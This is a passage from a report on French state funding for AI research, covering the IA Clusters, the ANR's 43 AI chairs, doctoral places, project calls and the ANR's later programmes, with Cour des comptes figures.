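| ANITI IA Cluster | Université de Toulouse | 3IA institute | 20 |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | 3IA institute | 20 |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | None | 20 |

All four institutes survived, but their funding differs widely. PRAIRIE alone received as much as the government had announced in 2019 for all four together. ANITI and Côte d'Azur each have €4 million a year, slightly less than the €4.7 million a year that an average 3IA institute could expect from the original €75 million. Paris-Saclay finally received its label, with one of the smallest grants. ENACT and SequoIA brought in Lorraine, Strasbourg and Rennes, where the first competition had created no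 institute.

Companies offered more than the 20% minimum at almost every site. The court's figures for private co-funding range from 20% at ANITI to 48% at ENACT, except for 220% at DATAIA and 222% at Côte d'Azur. Those two are so high that they may be misprints or may have been calculated differently.

The Prime Minister signed the funding decision on 4 November 2024, three years after the first announcement. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed the full €360 million and paid out €61 million. Much of the money pays for temporary staff, and the court doubted that competitive grants could sustain degree courses, which need permanent lecturers. A separate €40 million for chairs, conditional on universities creating permanent posts, was postponed to the third phase of the national strategy.

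The clusters aim to train 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. The five years that began with the Prime Minister's decision end in late 2029, just before the target date. The ANR planned to measure the first results in 2026, and any new funding is uncertain. In October, *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) reported that the €655 million the Prime Minister had promised for AI in June was not clearly visible in the 2027 budget bill.

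## The ANR's call for individual AI chairs and its other AI funding

The four institutes brought together about 500 of the more than 5,000 AI researchers that the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche counted in France. The government had expected the institutes to leave many researchers out. In a footnote to its call for institutes, the ANR (2018) told applicants that the state would also pay for individual chairs, to support excellent work anywhere in the country. France had about twenty AI chairs at the time, and under the ministry's plan of November 2018 the state would create 150 inside the institutes and 40 outside them.

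### From the plan to the call

The ministry wanted to model the 40 chairs on "Make Our Planet Great Again" and choose the holders in two steps. Early in 2019, Inria and the ANR would invite candidates from France and abroad. Those selected would then find a public laboratory willing to share the cost and submit a project to the ANR, which the institutes' jury would assess.

The ANR dropped the first step and opened the competition on 30 April 2019, six days after the government had named the institutes. Applicants had about two months to apply. *Chaires de recherche et d'enseignement en intelligence artificielle* (ANR, 2019), the call text, required a project description of up to ten pages, a CV and letters from co-funders in a single submission. Applicants could be of any nationality, but they needed the agreement of a French research body before they applied. That body's laboratory had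 to already offer a suitable setting and could not belong to a 3IA institute.

Each chair lasted four years. The holder had to do all their research on the chair's subject and spend at least half their time on the chair, though the ANR could relax this for people with a European Research Council grant. Holders and their teams also had to teach, in degree courses or continuing education, but the call set no minimum number of hours.

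The ANR offered between €400,000 and €600,000 per chair, and the host and its partners had to contribute at least as much again. Their contribution could include equipment and the salaries of permanent staff. If a professor costs a university €100,000 a year and gives half their time to the chair, the university can count €200,000 over four years, a third of the contribution required for the largest grant, without spending any new money. This made the chairs affordable for universities, but it also made backing existing staff cheaper than recruiting.

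The ANR formed a new evaluation committee instead of using the institutes' jury. Two members marked each application from 0 to 5 on six criteria: the candidate, the science, the method, the match between the project and its resources, the project's value to the host and the national programme, and its wider impact, including on the economy. The committee then ranked the projects, and the ANR, rather than the Prime Minister, decided how far down the ranking to fund.

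The call was open to every subject in AI. The ANR said it expected interdisciplinary proposals on ethics and the effects of AI on society. This was a clearer invitation than applicants for the institutes had received, but again no criterion rewarded such work. The defence ministry's innovation agency, the Agence de l'innovation de défense, could co-fund four chairs. It was interested in data from mixed sensors such as radar and sonar, the reliability and vulnerabilities of AI, decentralised processing, and AI against cyberattacks and disinformation. Hosts could not count the defence money towards their half of the funding.

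### From 40 chairs to 43

The ANR received 173 applications. According to the October newsletter of the Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019), the research programme that Inria coordinated, the agency then planned to fund 34 chairs that year. A third of the applicants, 58, said their work could fit the defence themes, which had only four places. Health was the most common application area, with 30 keyword mentions. Ethics or responsibility appeared 11 times and explainability 8 times. Only a quarter of the co-funding came from industry.

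By December the number of chairs had risen to 40. That month's newsletter of the Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019) dates the list to 12 December, so it may not have been final. The ANR's *National AI research strategy*, part of its annual report for 2019, gives 43, as does the Cour des comptes. The totals of 40 and 43 both include the four defence chairs, so these do not explain the difference. The ANR most likely added three projects after the December announcement.

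One application in four succeeded, for a total of 43 chairs. That was about twice the success rate that Villani had complained of in the ANR's ordinary calls. According to the annual report, the agency contributed €600,000 per chair, which would total €25.8 million if every holder received that much. At €400,000 per chair, the bottom of the range in the call, the total would have been €17.2 million. Even the higher total is little more than a third of the €70 million that the ministry had set aside for attracting and supporting talent, though that money also had to pay for doctorates. The ANR gives the number of defence chairs but not how much of their cost the defence agency paid.

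One of these four is SAIDA ("Security of AI for Defense Applications"). Its holder, Teddy Furon, is an Inria researcher at IRISA, a computer science laboratory in Brittany. IRISA had four chairs on the December list (IRISA, 2020). Another of IRISA's chairs, OTTOPIA, went to Nicolas Courty of the Université de Bretagne Sud, for applying optimal transport to satellite images and other observations of the Earth. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, which helps researchers compare datasets.

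The list also included a chair on ethics. *Responsible AI*, the ANR's summary of the project, places it within the European Union's policy on trustworthy AI. The project is based on the premise that designers, manufacturers and users all have to make a system "ethical by design" and keep it so throughout its life. This approach is broader than the proofs and certification Villani had in mind, and closer to law and public policy than to engineering.

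IRISA's four chairs are a good example of what the second competition was for, because Brittany had no institute. The chairs as a whole fit that purpose less well. The Cour des comptes found that universities had absorbed a large part of the 43 chairs into bigger ventures such as DATAIA at Paris-Saclay, Hi! PARIS and SCAI, Sorbonne Université's AI centre, all of which are in or near Paris. SCAI's *Research and teaching chairs in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) names three holders, Matthieu Cord, Laurence Devillers and Patrick Gallinari. The chairs therefore helped some regions without an institute, but they also gave the Paris region's other universities much of what they had missed in the first competition.

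### Attracting researchers from abroad

On its web page for the call, *Research and teaching chairs in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the ANR said that it wanted the best people to settle permanently in France. In April 2021 its scientific head for AI, Frédéric Precioso, told a parliamentary inquiry that each of the four institutes had attracted researchers from other countries, including some from the United States, and called this a real success (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 62*, 2021).

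The Cour des comptes later judged the recruitment disappointing. Precioso's account can also be true, since about twelve international chairs is enough for every institute to have had one. But the court's judgement is more reliable, because it covers a longer period and because Precioso was describing a programme he helped to run. He also spent the other half of his working week as a professor at Université Côte d'Azur, which led one of the institutes.

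The court's 8% covers only chairs inside the institutes, and the court gives no such figure for the other 43. Their share is unlikely to be much higher, because a foreign scientist had two months to arrange a French host and the host's half of the money, for a post that might last four years. The call's keywords include both keeping academics in France and attracting them, and the chairs probably did more to keep them.

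People in the field cited two obstacles, low pay and the difficulty of settling in. The ANR's grant could ease the first a little by paying the chair holder a bonus, or part of their salary if they had no permanent post. The call offered no help with settling in.

Keeping researchers in universities was hard too. Precioso told the inquiry that many of the 43 holders were on secondment, some full-time, to companies such as Safran, Valeo and Criteo. He did not think this was necessarily bad for research, since most of them kept working with their old laboratories, but it was a serious loss for teaching. The teaching duty brought some full-time researchers into the classroom, but Precioso said France was desperately short of lecturers in computer science and applied mathematics, and that it would struggle to double the number of AI graduates without creating posts. A four-year chair does not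 create a post, and by mid-2025 the state had spent nothing on the later scheme that tied chairs to permanent posts.

### Doctorates

The ministry also wanted to raise the number of AI doctorates from 250 to 500 a year. It planned to pay half the cost of each new place, with a laboratory or company paying the rest.

In June 2019 the ANR invited universities and other institutions that award doctorates to apply for whole programmes outside the institutes. The ANR's *Call for programmes* (2019) set a target of 200 contracts, and another association, the ANRT, would add about 100 CIFRE doctorates with companies. Applicants asked for 457 places in total, up to 50 each. The ANR chose 22 of the 29 institutions that applied, so the process was closer to sharing out places than to a competition. The 22 institutions received 274 places, with recruitment running until 2022.

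The Cour des comptes later counted about 300 doctoral contracts and about 100 CIFRE doctorates, so the state beat its combined target for the two schemes. It is less certain that the state doubled the yearly number of doctorates. The ministry also expected the institutes to supply more than 300, which would bring the total to about 700, or some 230 a year if universities recruited evenly over three years. This is close to the extra 250 a year that the ministry wanted, but only if none of these students would have found other funding.

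### Projects and joint laboratories

The largest sum promised to the ANR outside the institutes was €100 million by 2022 for AI research projects, mostly collaborations between teams. The agency used it to strengthen its general call, the yearly competition open to every discipline. In slides for researchers, the ANR (2019) put the extra money for AI that year at about €10 million, of which €4 million went to a committee that dealt only with AI. That committee funded 27 projects for €10.75 million and accepted 26% of applications, compared with 20% across computing and mathematics. The rest of the extra money paid for 11 more projects. These figures fit the annual report's totals for 2019 of about 40 AI projects and €17.6 million.

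At €10 million a year, the extra money would have fallen far short of €100 million by 2022. The ANR would have needed about €30 million in each of the next three years to reach that total. The effect on AI research is also hard to isolate. According to the ministry's dossier, the agency supported 61 AI projects in 2018, for €27 million, before the new money arrived. The two years' figures probably cover different calls, so they don't show whether spending rose or fell.

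A further €20 million was for joint laboratories with companies and for industrial chairs, and the companies were to match it. The ANR's existing programme, LabCom, had set up 122 joint laboratories with small and medium-sized firms since 2013, but only seven worked on AI, and the ministry wanted at least 50. The Cour des comptes gives no count of AI joint laboratories, so it isn't clear how close the ANR came to that target. On their own initiative, sixteen large groups, including Airbus, EDF and Thales, signed a manifesto and supported about ten chairs and more than a hundred doctorates.

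Several projects in the programme with Germany were quite practical, although it was meant for fundamental research. *21 projets sélectionnés dans le cadre de l'appel à projets franco-allemand*, from the French AI trade publication ActuIA, lists projects on automated driving, handwriting lessons, tunnelling and reducing the particles electric cars emit when braking. A separate call with Germany and Japan produced nine projects, listed in ActuIA's *L'ANR dévoile les 9 projets sélectionnés dans le cadre de l'appel franco-germano-japonais*. Two of them concern safety or regulation. TOSAI is about modelling moving three-dimensional scenes for safer AI, and RECOMP is about checking in real time that an AI system complies with the rules.

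### What the ANR has run since

The ANR became much more important in the second phase of the strategy. Including the IA Clusters, it was the operator for at least €724 million of the €1,055 million budget. Its main programmes apart from the clusters stood as follows on 30 June 2025, according to the Cour des comptes:

| Programme | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Paid (€ million) |
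|---|---|---|---|
| Training for future skills, AI share | 200 | 89 | 43.7 |
| AI research programme (PEPR IA) | 73 | 61.5 | 25 |
| Extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer | 40 | 40 | 39.6 |
| Test facilities for AI on local devices | 24.9 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Engineers to support users of Jean Zay | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Open-source software, chiefly scikit-learn | 7.9 | 7.9 | 2.9 |

The training programme is the largest, but the court thought that it risked scattering money over many small projects without changing how universities teach.

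PEPR IA is the main research programme, and the CEA, the CNRS and Inria lead it together. The government announced it in November 2021, committed the first money in October 2023 and launched it in 2024. It has nine projects and more than 50 teams, which work on AI that needs little energy or runs inside devices, on trustworthy and distributed AI, and on the mathematics behind AI. One purpose of the work on trust was to control the risk of "emballement", or AI running out of control, which Villani had thought remote in 2018.

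By 2025 the programme had involved 150 researchers and recruited 150 new doctoral students. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of its papers, two-thirds of them at leading venues. This was a quick start, since the programme had received only a third of its money. Its subjects date from 2021, when generative AI was not a priority even after a wide consultation of scientists. After ChatGPT appeared, the government set up a separate €58 million call for open generative AI resources and chose Bpifrance, the public investment bank, to run it instead of the ANR.
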